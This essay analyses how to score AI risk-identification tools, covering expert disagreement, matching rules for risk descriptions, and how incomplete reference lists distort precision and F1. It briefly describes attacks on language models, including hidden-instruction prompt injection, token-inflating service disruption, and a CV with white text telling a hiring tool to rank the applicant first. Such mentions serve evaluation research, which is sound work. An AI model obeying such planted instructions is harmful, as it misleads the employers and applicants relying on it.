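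The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide than about answers on ADHD, with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.46 points. An evaluator who kept only the cases with clear agreement would therefore tend to discard serious ones.

Evidence about likelihood also may not settle a disagreement about severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating how often a model answers harmful requests by multiplying the share it doesn't refuse by how common such requests are. Applying this formula to the paper's figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, gives one answer involving self-harm in about 90,000 queries and one involving sexual content in about 110. (The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.) These estimates show which kind of answer is more frequent, but not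 whether one answer about self-harm is worse than 800 about sexual content. Of the 210 safety benchmarks the paper reviews, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification.

Experts also have to decide whose harm to count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks. Its framing probably undercounts risks to animals, as the paper acknowledges, and the undercount would remain even if the experts agreed more.

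Experts also disagree because they judge risk against different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that AI developers variously compare a model's risks with human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. If a company's recruiters already discriminate, two experts could accept the same data about its hiring tool and still disagree. One might compare the tool with the recruiters and say it adds no risk, while the other might compare it with a fair process and consider the risk serious.

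### What developers and researchers emphasise

A reference list built from one profession's concerns will also reflect that profession's emphasis. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) extracted 2,863 distinct risks from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. They compared developers' concerns with the MIT repository, which collects risks from research, and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

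| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus system failures and limitations | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

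The first row combines two categories, and its figure for researchers is what remains after subtracting the others. A tool that reproduced the developers' list would include a lot about bias and technical failures but little about fraud or job losses.

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation. The evidence that researchers overlook malicious use is weak. It accounts for 17 percent of the repository's 967 entries, or more than 160, and its share of incidents depends on what journalists cover. The developers' figures also count repeated mentions, and 96 percent of the risk sections in model cards were exact copies of others, so a widely copied card has a large influence on the figures.

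Some of the disagreement comes from differences in scope. One developer listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk of a text-to-video model, while the incident database records a scam that used deepfake videos to take money from Canadian immigrants. The developer was describing what the model could do, without knowing who would use it. The two descriptions are compatible, but a company can learn much more about what to prevent from the incident.

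### Errors that may not be errors

Rao and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4o could reproduce the MIT repository's own labels across the repository's seven broad categories. Its accuracy was 83 percent and its macro F1 was 0.81. When they examined the mistakes, many looked defensible. For example, one entry describes how AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The repository puts it under discrimination and toxicity, while GPT-4o labeled it misinformation. Because the entry covers three harms but has only one label, two reasonable answers would be marked wrong.

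Another entry describes an ideal system that people use for a purpose its creators didn't intend. GPT-4o classified this as malicious use, while the repository lists it as a system safety problem. Either label is defensible, since an unintended use may or may not be malicious. Rao and colleagues give only a few examples, so we don't know what share of the errors were defensible.

How people check a label also affects the result. GPT-4o matched 84 percent of the labels people had given to a sample of 50 risks from model cards. But when the researchers reviewed its classifications for the whole catalogue, they judged fewer than 1 percent to be wrong. This is probably because a reviewer who sees a suggested label only has to decide whether it is acceptable, whereas someone labelling from scratch picks the one that seems best. Allowing several labels for each risk would probably bring the two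 results closer.

### How much a list can leave out

Many evaluators use a published taxonomy as their reference list of risks so they don't have to ask experts to write one. Piorkowski and colleagues see no obvious way to identify any one taxonomy as universally correct. Whichever taxonomy an evaluator picks, a tool gets no credit for finding a risk it leaves out.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps in security benchmarks by comparing them with a grid of attacks on language models. The grid combines four attacker goals with six kinds of technique. Three major benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, and three other benchmarks add none. None of the six benchmarks includes attacks that disrupt a service, although one published attack made a model generate 46 times as many tokens. The hiring tool could pass every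 test in these benchmarks and still be vulnerable to a CV designed to run up a large computing bill.

The 25 percent figure depends on counting cells rather than attack types. The covered cells contain about 80 percent of the 507 attack types in the audit's taxonomy, because researchers have concentrated on the same areas as the benchmarks. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because the number of known attacks reflects research attention more than danger. Their objection is fair, but giving every cell equal weight doesn't measure danger either, and four of the uncovered cells contain no attack types.

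The audit's own taxonomy also has a gap, because it contains no attack types that steal information through instructions hidden in outside text. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test for them. The taxonomy may classify these attacks under another goal, but either way, anyone using it as a reference list would misjudge a tool that reported them in the expected place.

Most safety benchmarks share the basic limitation. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 they reviewed evaluate only predefined, known risks.

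### Deciding which experts' risks to include

When several experts write the reference list, the evaluator needs an inclusion rule, which sets how many of them must name a risk before it counts. Suppose three experts name 20 different risks between them for the hiring tool. At least two experts name 8 of these, and all three name 3. A system reports 12 risks. Of these, 8 match a risk on the full list, 6 match one that at least two experts named, and 3 match one that all three named.

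| A risk counts if named by | Risks on the list | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any expert | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| At least two experts | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| All three experts | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The system's answer is the same in every row. A seller could truthfully say that it found all the risks the experts agreed on, and a critic could say that it missed 60 percent of all the risks the experts named.

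As the rule becomes stricter, precision can only stay the same or fall, because the system still reports 12 risks and fewer of them count. Recall can rise or fall, and it rises here because the system, like the experts, tends to find the more obvious risks.

Majority voting among three experts drops any risk that only one of them named, on the assumption that it is probably a mistake. That assumption may be right if the experts have the same background. But if one is an employment lawyer and the other two are engineers, the vote would remove a legal risk that only the lawyer knew enough to identify, and that risk may be the most valuable item on the list.

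The evaluator can also weight each risk by the number of experts who named it. The list then has a total weight of 31 (3 × 3 + 5 × 2 + 12 × 1), and the system's matches have a weight of 17 (3 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1), for a weighted recall of 0.55. This keeps the lawyer's risk on the list, at a third of the weight of a risk that all three experts named. The number of experts who named a risk doesn't measure how serious it is, so the evaluator should also publish the results under the simpler rules.

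### What would settle each kind of disagreement

Experts can often settle factual disagreements quickly. If two experts disagree about whether the hiring tool penalises career breaks, someone can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in whether they include a break. Disagreements about likelihood usually take longer to settle because they require records from real use. Koçak and colleagues expect disagreements about forecasts to narrow as evidence accumulates, but a company may need its list of risks before launch.

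Clear instructions can resolve many disagreements about category and scope. The evaluator can specify who will use the tool, what to compare it with and whether a risk can have several labels, then ask the experts to label the same cases again. If they agree much more the second time, they were probably answering different questions before.

Someone with the authority to decide must settle disagreements about severity and whose harm matters, preferably after hearing from the people affected. Some industries make such decisions openly. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers can't set these limits by estimating a plant's risk, because the limits depend on how much risk people should have to accept.

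If nobody has the authority to decide what counts as a risk, the evaluator can keep separate reference lists. Suppose one group of experts counts harm to recruiters and another counts only harm to applicants. The evaluator can score each tool against both lists. If one tool does better on both, a buyer can choose it without resolving the disagreement. If a different tool does better on each list, the buyer has to decide whose harm matters before choosing.

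## When two descriptions count as the same risk

Even when everyone accepts a reference list, an evaluator has to decide which of its risks a model has found. Suppose an expert wrote that the hiring tool ranks applicants with career breaks too low, and a model reported that the tool penalises people returning from parental leave. The model gets a true positive if the evaluator counts these as the same risk, and otherwise gets both a false positive and a false negative. In the earlier example with 6 hits, 2 false alarms and 4 misses, rejecting one of the 6 matches lowers F1 from 0.67 to 10/18 = 0.56.

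### Identifiers and shared words

The simplest matching rule compares identifiers. This works when both descriptions use identifiers from the same fixed list, such as the 24 MIT categories or the public numbering of known software vulnerabilities. It fails when people or models make up their own names. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes an early version of its hazard-analysis tool that compared models' findings by identifier and reported 100 percent disagreement when the models had given the same parts of a system different names.

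Scientists have the same problem with the names of chemical compounds. In *LeMat-Synth* (2025), a toolbox for extracting recipes for materials from research papers, one annotator might write "hydroxyapatite" and another its formula. Matching names with a language model roughly doubled the number of linked pairs, though two of the new links were wrong because they dropped part of a compound's name. Some of the human annotators' names were too vague for any method to link, as is an entry in a reference list that just says "bias".

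A slightly more flexible rule counts shared words, usually after removing common ones such as "of" and "the":

- Jaccard similarity = number of different words in both descriptions / number of different words in either

The evaluator counts two descriptions as a match when their similarity reaches a threshold, which is 0.4 in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*. Two of the models in that study listed possible losses from a car's automatic emergency braking. DeepSeek-V3 wrote "Unintended braking causing rear-end collisions", while Claude Sonnet 4 gave a longer description that also covered rear-end collisions caused by inappropriate braking. Together, the two descriptions contain about 12 different words and share 3 of them, so their similarity is 0.25 and they don't count as a match. This method also treats "collision" and "collisions" as different words.

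Word overlap mostly misses real matches. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark for code review, found that word overlap underestimates how many valid comments a model makes. It can also accept false matches. "Ranks women below equally suitable men" and "ranks men below equally suitable women" describe opposite risks, but they have a Jaccard similarity of 1 because they contain the same words.

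Evaluators who work with code can also compare locations, but this can produce false matches. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tests reviewers on 150 planted errors and counts a finding as a match if it scores at least 2 points. A finding gets 3 points for the right line, or 1 for a line within five of it, plus 1 for the right type of error and up to 4 for shared keywords. A finding on the right line therefore counts as a match even if it describes a different problem.

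### Similarity of meaning

An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, a vector, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors. Software then compares two vectors a and b:

- Cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embedding vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, and the evaluator again sets a threshold above which two descriptions count as the same risk. Mollaeefar and colleagues used embeddings to match the threats identified by the tools to those identified by humans.

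Although embeddings handle paraphrase much better than word overlap does, they tend to match descriptions that share a topic but differ in substance. For example, "the recruiter relies too heavily on the score" and "the recruiter ignores the score" would probably get similar vectors, even though the risks are nearly opposite.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* compared the two methods on pairs of analyses by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The match rate is the number of matched items divided by the length of the longer list. An unsafe control action is a command that would lead to a hazard in some circumstances, and the controller is whoever or whatever gives it.

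| Type of item | Matched by word overlap | Matched by embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 25.7% | 86.8% |
| Hazards | 19.6% | 70.7% |
| Controllers | 75.3% | 78.7% |
| Unsafe control actions | 22.2% | 75.2% |
| Safety constraints | 15.7% | 58.4% |

The methods nearly agree on controllers, which have short names. For the other four types, the match rate from word overlap was 43 to 61 percentage points lower. A reader could conclude from the word-overlap column that the models largely disagree about the hazards, and from the other column that they largely agree.

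The paper treats the embedding rate as an upper bound that other matchers should approach, which seems to put too much trust in embeddings. All the hazards concern the same system, so many will have similar vectors even when they describe different risks, and the paper reports no human check of the matched pairs. The true rate for hazards could be close to 70 percent or well below it.

The similarity threshold also matters a lot. *AegisShield* (2025), which compares generated security threats with expert ones, counts two descriptions as a match if their similarity is at least 0.7, while *Who Analyses the Analyser?* uses 0.5. These thresholds aren't directly comparable, because the same similarity score can mean different things for different embedding models and kinds of text. But many of AegisShield's matches are close to its threshold. In one of its 15 case studies, the matches have an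 average similarity of only 0.724. Since none is below 0.7, at most 24 percent can be at 0.8 or above, so a threshold of 0.8 would remove at least three quarters of them.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for finding bugs in software, uses similarity only as a filter. It computes six similarity measures for each pair of bug reports, discards the pair if all six are low, and gives the rest to a language model. This is a better use of a threshold, because a loose threshold does little harm when a later step rejects the false matches.

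### Language models and people as matchers

An LLM judge can consider context that a similarity score ignores. Paina and colleagues ask their judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, whether fixing the root cause of either bug in a pair would also fix the other. On a test set with 67 expert-validated matches among 17,177 pairs, it averaged 98.8 percent precision and 97.6 percent recall over five runs. All its errors were on three pairs that the researchers themselves consider debatable. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because a judge that called every pair different would be right 99.6 percent of the time.

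Even a small rate of false matches can inflate measured recall. Suppose the reference list has 30 risks and a tool reports 50 items. The tool has found 10 of the risks, and the judge recognises all 10 but wrongly accepts 1 percent of the non-matching pairs. Each of the 20 missed risks has 50 chances to be matched by mistake. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99^50 = 0.39, so on average about 8 missed risks will count as found. Measured recall is then about 18/30 = 0.60, when the true figure is 10/30 = 0.33. A longer list of reported items would raise measured recall further.

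Missed matches distort recall less than false matches do. A judge that overlooks a tenth of the real matches lowers recall by about a tenth, however long the lists are. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) found mainly this kind of error. Its judge agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings, and both disagreements were matches that the judge had rejected. The researchers also checked every match the judge accepted in the evaluation and found only one mistake, which is good evidence that few accepted matches were false. The evidence on missed matches is weaker, because two misses would be minor if the sample contained 40 real matches but serious if it contained 5.

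Other results are weaker. *From Static to Dynamic* used two judges to decide whether a review comment identified a known defect, and their agreement scores with human annotators were 0.70 and 0.67. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), another code review benchmark, reports a kappa of 0.75 for its judge. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a judge grouped five answers by meaning and gave the set a confidence score. Its score matched that of human experts in 66 percent of cases and was within one point in 91 percent. The paper calls the judge a robust proxy for human grouping, but the 66 percent figure is more relevant to an evaluator who needs a yes or no for each pair.

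*Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports the lowest agreement, a kappa of 0.39, though for a slightly different task from pairing two findings. A keyword scanner and GPT-4o each checked whether a hazard analysis covered each of 29 safety principles. Across five versions of the tool's instructions, the scanner found 12 or 13 of the 21 principles on how to carry out an analysis, while GPT-4o's count ranged from 5 to 21. The researchers consider GPT-4o the less reliable of the two, and its wider range supports that view. But a scanner that looks for fixed phrases can be consistent and still wrong, so the low kappa doesn't show how many of GPT-4o's answers were mistakes.

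The best results come from code, where each finding names a file and lines and usually has a definite fix. A risk such as "recruiters may defer to the score" has neither, so a judge with 98 percent precision on bugs may not do as well on risks described in prose.

Human ratings are the usual standard for checking a judge, and people agree well when the question is narrow. The two security researchers in the code auditing study agreed on all 50 findings. Broader comparisons leave more room for opinion. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), three AI safety researchers rated the similarity of pairs of documents on 15 topics, from 0 (almost different content) to 5 (almost identical). The standard deviation of their scores was generally within 1, which the paper treats as good agreement. But scores of 2 ("limited" consistency), 3 ("partial") and 4 ("broad") would also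 meet that standard, and if 3 or more counted as a match, one of the three raters would reject it.

### One reported item, several listed risks

The matcher also needs a rule for descriptions at different levels of detail. Suppose 4 of the 10 listed risks for the hiring tool concern privacy: the company keeps CVs too long, sends them to the vendor, shows recruiters applicants' health information, and lets the vendor train models on the data. A model reports only one item, "privacy harm".

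| Rule | Listed risks found | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item may match several risks | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| One item may match only one risk | 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| The item must say enough to judge whether it applies | 0 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A recall of 0.40 is too high, since the model has not distinguished any of the four risks. The one-to-one rule gives less credit, but the evaluator has to choose arbitrarily which risk the model found. The last rule is best for most purposes, because a developer who reads "privacy harm" still has to do the whole analysis. However, someone has to decide how specific a description must be, preferably by writing examples before seeing any tool's output.

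The opposite problem arises when the tool is more specific than the list. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) used GPT-5 to extract attacks and defences from papers on mobile networks. Of the 125 items it extracted, 51 matched entries on a list that people had compiled by hand. Another 24 were parts or steps of larger entries on that list. Precision is 51/125 = 0.41 if these 24 count as errors and 75/125 = 0.60 if they count as matches. An evaluator could also merge each fragment into its larger entry, which gives 51/101 = 0.50 if GPT-5 had reported the larger entries too. All three figures treat the other 50 items as wrong.

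Splitting the reference list also changes the score. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that looks for faults in benchmarks, using 17 expert revisions as the reference. They divided the revisions into 24 issues, and a group of five models exactly matched 20 of them (83.3 percent). Counted by revision, the same result could be anywhere from 13 to 17 out of 17, depending on where the four misses fall and whether finding one issue in a revision is enough to count it as found.

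Tu and colleagues give their tool two tests for choosing the level of detail. The tool should report two findings as one if a single fix would resolve both, and each finding should contain only one problem. These tests are also useful for risks, but they are harder to apply to them. For example, having a recruiter reread every rejected application might reduce both parsing errors and discrimination, which are clearly different risks. The first test must therefore count only fixes that address the cause, such as repairing the parser. Otherwise, nearly all risks would be merged.

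### Several reported items, one listed risk

Language models often repeat themselves in different words. Suppose a model reports 8 items, of which 5 are versions of the career-break risk and 3 match nothing. Its recall is 1/10 under any of the usual rules, but its precision isn't:

| Treatment of duplicates | Precision |
|---|---|
| Every version counts as correct | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| The first counts as correct and the others as false positives | 1/8 = 0.13 |
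| The evaluator merges the versions first | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The first rule rewards repetition, and the second penalizes it as if the repeated risk were false. Merging duplicates reflects the model's judgement more fairly, but a reader still has to get through all 8 items, so an evaluator might report the number of duplicates separately.

Paina and colleagues use the first rule, while *SWE-PRBench* and *When Does a Second Model Help?* give each known problem credit only once. Precision scores from these benchmarks therefore measure somewhat different things. Under the first rule, the number of correct reported items (5) differs from the number of listed risks found (1), so F1 can't be calculated from a single count of true positives. The evaluator has to compute precision and recall separately and then take their harmonic mean.

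Merging matched descriptions can combine different risks when the matches form a chain. A judge might match "ranks applicants with career breaks too low" with "penalises parental leave", and match "penalises parental leave" with "ranks women too low". If software merges everything connected by a match, career breaks and sex discrimination become one risk, even if the judge would reject that pair. Paina and colleagues note that two descriptions that match a third may not match each other. They still merge connected reports when they combine repeated runs, which in one case reduced 27,737 findings to 7,472. They limit the problem when removing duplicates from the reference list by using a stricter rule that requires a shared root cause.

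Merging too much also lowers a capture–recapture estimate, just as missed matches raise it.

### Filling in a template

A fixed template seems to avoid many of these problems because each risk has a set place in it. In STPA, an analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe: nobody gives it, someone gives it when they shouldn't, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* creates a slot for each combination of controller, command and type of failure. The model must write an unsafe control action in each slot or explain why none applies.

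When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool itself, it filled all 156 slots. Every entry had a linked hazard and a safety constraint, and every constraint had a measurable condition, a way to verify it and someone responsible. The researchers say the software guarantees a complete chain from losses to constraints, so they don't count this completeness as a finding about the model.

A model can fill its template and still miss real hazards, because it also decides which controllers and commands the template includes. Suppose the analysis of the hiring tool includes the ranking software and the recruiter but leaves out the vendor, who can update the underlying model without telling anyone. The template will have no slot for a harmful update but will still be 100 percent full. In one comparison, GPT-4o wrote 48 unsafe control actions for the hazard-analysis tool and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 248 from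 the same description, though both filled the templates they had created.

A filled slot can also contain something false, trivial or already covered by another slot. Claude Opus 4.8 didn't mark any of its 156 slots as not applicable. All of them may apply, but a model that always finds something to write would produce the same result. The researchers acknowledge that no safety engineers have scored these analyses, so nobody knows how many of the 156 entries describe hazards worth acting on.

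Templates also generate many entries from each input. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* notes that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Overlooking one command could therefore remove up to 16 scenarios from the final list. If an evaluator uses the 320 scenarios as the reference list, recall will depend much more on which commands a tool considered than on how well it analyzed each one.

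### What an evaluation should publish

The choice of matching rule can change a study's conclusion. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested how many marked errors a model found in a text, with and without access to the source material. When a small language model judged whether each complaint identified the marked error, access to the source raised the share of errors found from 65 to 91 percent. A supposedly stricter rule counted an error as found if the complaint quoted text that overlapped with it. Under that rule, the model found 95 percent without the source and 92 percent with it. The figure without the source was so high because the model quoted enough of the text to cover most of the errors by accident. A reader who saw only the second result would think the source material did not help.

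For a risk evaluation, the most useful things to publish are:

- The rule itself, including the full prompt if a language model applies it. It should say whether one item can match several risks, what happens to duplicates, and how much a partial match is worth. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, counts a partial match in code review as half a true positive.
- Any similarity threshold, and how the evaluator chose it. A threshold tuned on the same answers it will score may favour whichever tool those answers came from.
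- A sample of decisions checked by people who don't know which tool wrote each item. A random sample of 100 pairs from Paina and colleagues' test set would contain less than one match on average, so the evaluator should sample accepted and rejected pairs separately and include plenty of near misses. If people check 50 accepted matches and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 6 percent.
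- The scores under other reasonable rules. If a tool fully matches 4 of 10 risks and partly matches another 4, its recall is 0.40, 0.60 or 0.80, depending on whether a partial match counts as nothing, half or one.

Tu and colleagues do some of this by reporting exact matches separately from partial ones and checking by hand every exact match behind their main result for the expert revisions. Publishing the reported items and the reference list as well would let others apply a different rule without rerunning the tools. If changing the rule reverses the order of two tools, the evaluator should report both orders without ranking one tool above the other.

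## What precision and F1 show when the reference list is incomplete

Even with a good matching rule, some reported risks will match nothing on the reference list. Suppose one reported risk is that applicants could hide white text in a CV telling the hiring tool to rank them first, and none of the experts thought of this. The evaluator could count it as a false alarm, as a discovery, or as not yet judged. This choice can change which of two models gets the higher F1.

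### False alarm, discovery or unknown

Counting every unlisted risk as a false alarm takes little work and applies the same rule to every tool. It also stops developers from arguing, after seeing the results, that each of their tool's apparent mistakes was an insight. If several experts studied the system for days and none mentioned a risk, that is some evidence that the risk doesn't matter much.

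This rule can also make sense when the user only needs an answer to a specific question. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tests AI agents that decide whether alerts from a code scanner are genuine. If an agent correctly rejects an alert but finds a different security flaw in the same code, the evaluation counts its answer as incorrect, because the developer only has to decide whether to act on that alert. The paper acknowledges that this may understate the agent's value.

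One reason to treat unlisted risks as discoveries is that people use these tools partly to find what they would have missed. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which describes a system in which language models debate the unstated limitations of scientific papers, also provides some direct evidence. The researchers randomly sampled 100 outputs that matched nothing on their reference list and concluded that 67 weren't really errors.

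However, 40 of those 67 described a real limitation in more detail than the reference list did. For example, the system might name a specific missing experiment where the list includes only a general complaint that there were too few. These 40 were failures to match the system's points to items already on the list. Only the other 27 were plausibly valid points that the list lacked, and the researchers who judged them were grading their own system.

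Until someone checks an unlisted risk, "unknown" is the most accurate label. Machine learning researchers call this kind of data *positive-unlabelled*, because some items have a positive label and the rest have none. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) reviews 51 articles on such data and notes that many popular measures can't be calculated precisely without full labels. But labelling a risk "unknown" doesn't produce a score, and a company choosing between two tools needs some way to compare them.

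### How missing risks change the scores

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) gives an example with eight items. Three have a positive label, and one of the five unlabelled items is also positive. A system that flags exactly the four real positives makes no mistakes, but an evaluator who treats unlabelled items as negative will calculate its precision as 3/4.

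To see what happens in general, let T be the number of true risks and c the share of them on the reference list. A tool reports n risks, of which v are valid, and a share s of those valid risks are on the list. If everything on the list is real and the matching is perfect, then:

- Measured precision = sv / n = s × true precision
- Measured recall = sv / (cT) = (s / c) × true recall
- Measured F1 = 2sv / (n + cT)
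- True F1 = 2v / (n + T)

If the list is a random sample of the true risks, s is about equal to c for every tool. Measured precision is then about c times true precision, while measured recall is roughly unbiased. If half of the true risks are on the list, a tool that reports nothing false would still have a measured precision of only about 0.50. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) likewise explains that, with random labelling, an evaluator can estimate recall from the labelled positives but can't estimate precision or F1 directly.

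If the reference list is a random sample of the true risks, it lowers every tool's precision by about the same factor, so it tends to preserve the ranking by precision. It also tends to preserve the ranking by recall, but it can reverse the ranking by F1. Suppose there are 40 true risks and a random half are on the list. One tool reports 60 risks, 34 of them valid, for a true F1 of 0.68. Another reports 20, 18 of them valid, for a true F1 of 0.60. If half of each tool's valid risks are on the list, their measured F1 scores are 0.43 and 0.45. The first tool's score falls more because it reported more risks.

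The survey's alternative to F1, recall squared divided by the share of items flagged, avoids this problem. When two tools assess the same system, dividing instead by the number of risks each tool reports gives the same ranking. The longer list correctly ranks first, with a score of 0.85² / 60 = 0.0120 against 0.45² / 20 = 0.0101 for the shorter one. This works because the score is proportional to precision times recall, but it still requires the reference list to be a random sample of the real risks.

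Real reference lists are rarely random samples of the true risks. They tend to contain well-known risks, which also appear in language models' training data, so a tool's valid risks are more likely to be on the list than other true risks are. In the formulas, s is then larger than c, which inflates recall and reduces the loss of precision. If experts leave out risks that seem too obvious to mention, s can instead be smaller than c, which makes measured recall too low.

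### How the worse tool can win

Suppose again that there are 40 true risks and 20 of them are on the list. System A reports 30 risks, of which 24 are valid, and 12 of those 24 are on the list. System B reports 12 risks, of which 10 are valid, and all 10 are on the list.

| | System A, measured | System A, true | System B, measured | System B, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 12/30 = 0.40 | 24/30 = 0.80 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
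| Recall | 12/20 = 0.60 | 24/40 = 0.60 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

A finds obvious and obscure risks equally well, so the incomplete list halves its measured precision but doesn't change its measured recall. B finds only risks that the experts also found, so its measured precision stays the same and its measured recall doubles. A company that chose B for its higher measured F1 would miss 30 of the 40 risks, compared with 16 if it had chosen A.

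The evaluator can't detect this mistake from the measured scores, because they would be the same if the 20 listed risks were the only real ones and A had made up its other 18. In that case, B would be the better choice. The evaluator has to look at A's unlisted risks to find out whether they are real.

### Testing RiskRAG against model cards

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem when they tested RiskRAG, a tool that drafts risk reports for AI models. It takes a description of a model, finds the most similar models on Hugging Face, and uses GPT-4o to turn the risk sections of their model cards into a list of separate risks. It also retrieves related cases from the AI Incident Database.

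The researchers had no complete lists of risks to compare with. Of about 461,000 model cards, only 14 percent had a section on risks, and removing duplicates left 2,672. They used the most downloaded tenth of these, 267 cards, as "pseudo ground truth" because popular models tend to have better documentation. About a fifth of those cards contained no usable risks, leaving 215.

The results below are for the retrieval model the researchers eventually chose. The first column, k, is the number of similar model cards the tool retrieved, not the number of risks it reported. I calculated the last two columns from the published averages, assuming that each match counts once in both precision and recall.

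| Cards retrieved (k) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reported risks per listed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 3.8 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 5.2 |

Rao and colleagues give less weight to precision than to recall for two reasons. The model cards are probably incomplete, so a risk missing from a card may still apply. RiskRAG can also remove irrelevant risks in a later step, which this test left out. When the researchers read the output for the ten most downloaded models, they found most of the risks were relevant and missing from the original cards. For Google's flan-t5-large, for example, the card mentioned biased training data and harmful content, and RiskRAG added hallucination, misinformation and unsupported languages. The researchers preferred k = 10, although F1 was highest at k = 5.

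This is a good explanation for why precision is low, but not for why it falls as k increases. The model cards are equally incomplete at every value of k, so if they list a random sample of the true risks, true precision must also have fallen by about half between k = 5 and k = 15.

Over the same range, the tool reported about three additional risks for every listed one, but recall rose by only 0.07. So about 2 percent of the additional risks matched a listed risk that the tool hadn't already found. If the cards were random samples of the true risks, they would have to contain at least 32 percent of them, because true precision at k = 5 can't exceed 1. At most about 7 percent of the additional risks would then be valid and new.

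The additional risks could instead be valid ones that developers rarely write down, which would make the cards far from random. But Rao and colleagues also found more ordinary causes, including repeated risks and risks that applied only to a similar model. Their manual check doesn't show how common each cause was, because they give no counts and looked only at k = 10. Some of the additional risks also seem close to listed ones. For flan-t5-large, they count toxicity as an addition even though the card already covered harmful content. Judging 50 additional risks at each value of k would have made it much easier to choose between these explanations.

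### What false alarms cost

A tool that reports every conceivable problem gives its users more to read, and they may believe some of the false reports. When evaluators know which answers are wrong, they often find many false alarms. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that language models explained real attacks fairly accurately but also flagged a lot of harmless activity, apparently in reaction to unusual names and high volumes of activity.

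*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on part of the daily work of security analysts at a large technology company. The models had to decide which of 488 articles deserved further analysis. Given short descriptions, GPT-4o had a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.36. The recall figures imply that 99 articles were worth analysing, so GPT-4o found 98 of those 99 but accepted about 273 articles in total. The models are now old, but the trade-off between recall and precision is still a useful example.

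Chen and colleagues warn that accepting too many articles may increase analysts' workload. I think that depends on what the analysts would do otherwise. If they would read all 488, GPT-4o spares them 215 articles but makes them miss a useful one. If a colleague would give them an accurate shortlist of 99, GPT-4o nearly triples their reading. The mistakes could waste a lot of time, since the analysts said working through one incident usually takes several hours.

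False alarms can mislead people. In one case, a model mistook the identifier of a software change for the fingerprint of a malicious file, which could have misdirected an analyst. But the company's own research tool, which combines language models with outside databases and expert feedback, found that attackers were exploiting MikroTik devices that shipped with an administrator account and a blank password. An analyst had missed this after reading several articles. A rule that penalises every unexpected finding would discourage useful discoveries like this as well as false alarms.

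A pilot experiment in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) suggests that readers don't reliably filter out false threats. In it, 41 master's students judged 10 real and 10 bogus security threats. Some could ask ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, some received a diagram of the system, some had both, and some had neither. I calculated F1 and the number of correct decisions from the group averages.

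| Help | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | F1 | Correct decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 0.72 | 14.3 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 0.78 | 14.7 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0.62 | 12.5 |
| Diagram and ChatGPT | 8.1 | 7.4 | 0.64 | 10.7 |

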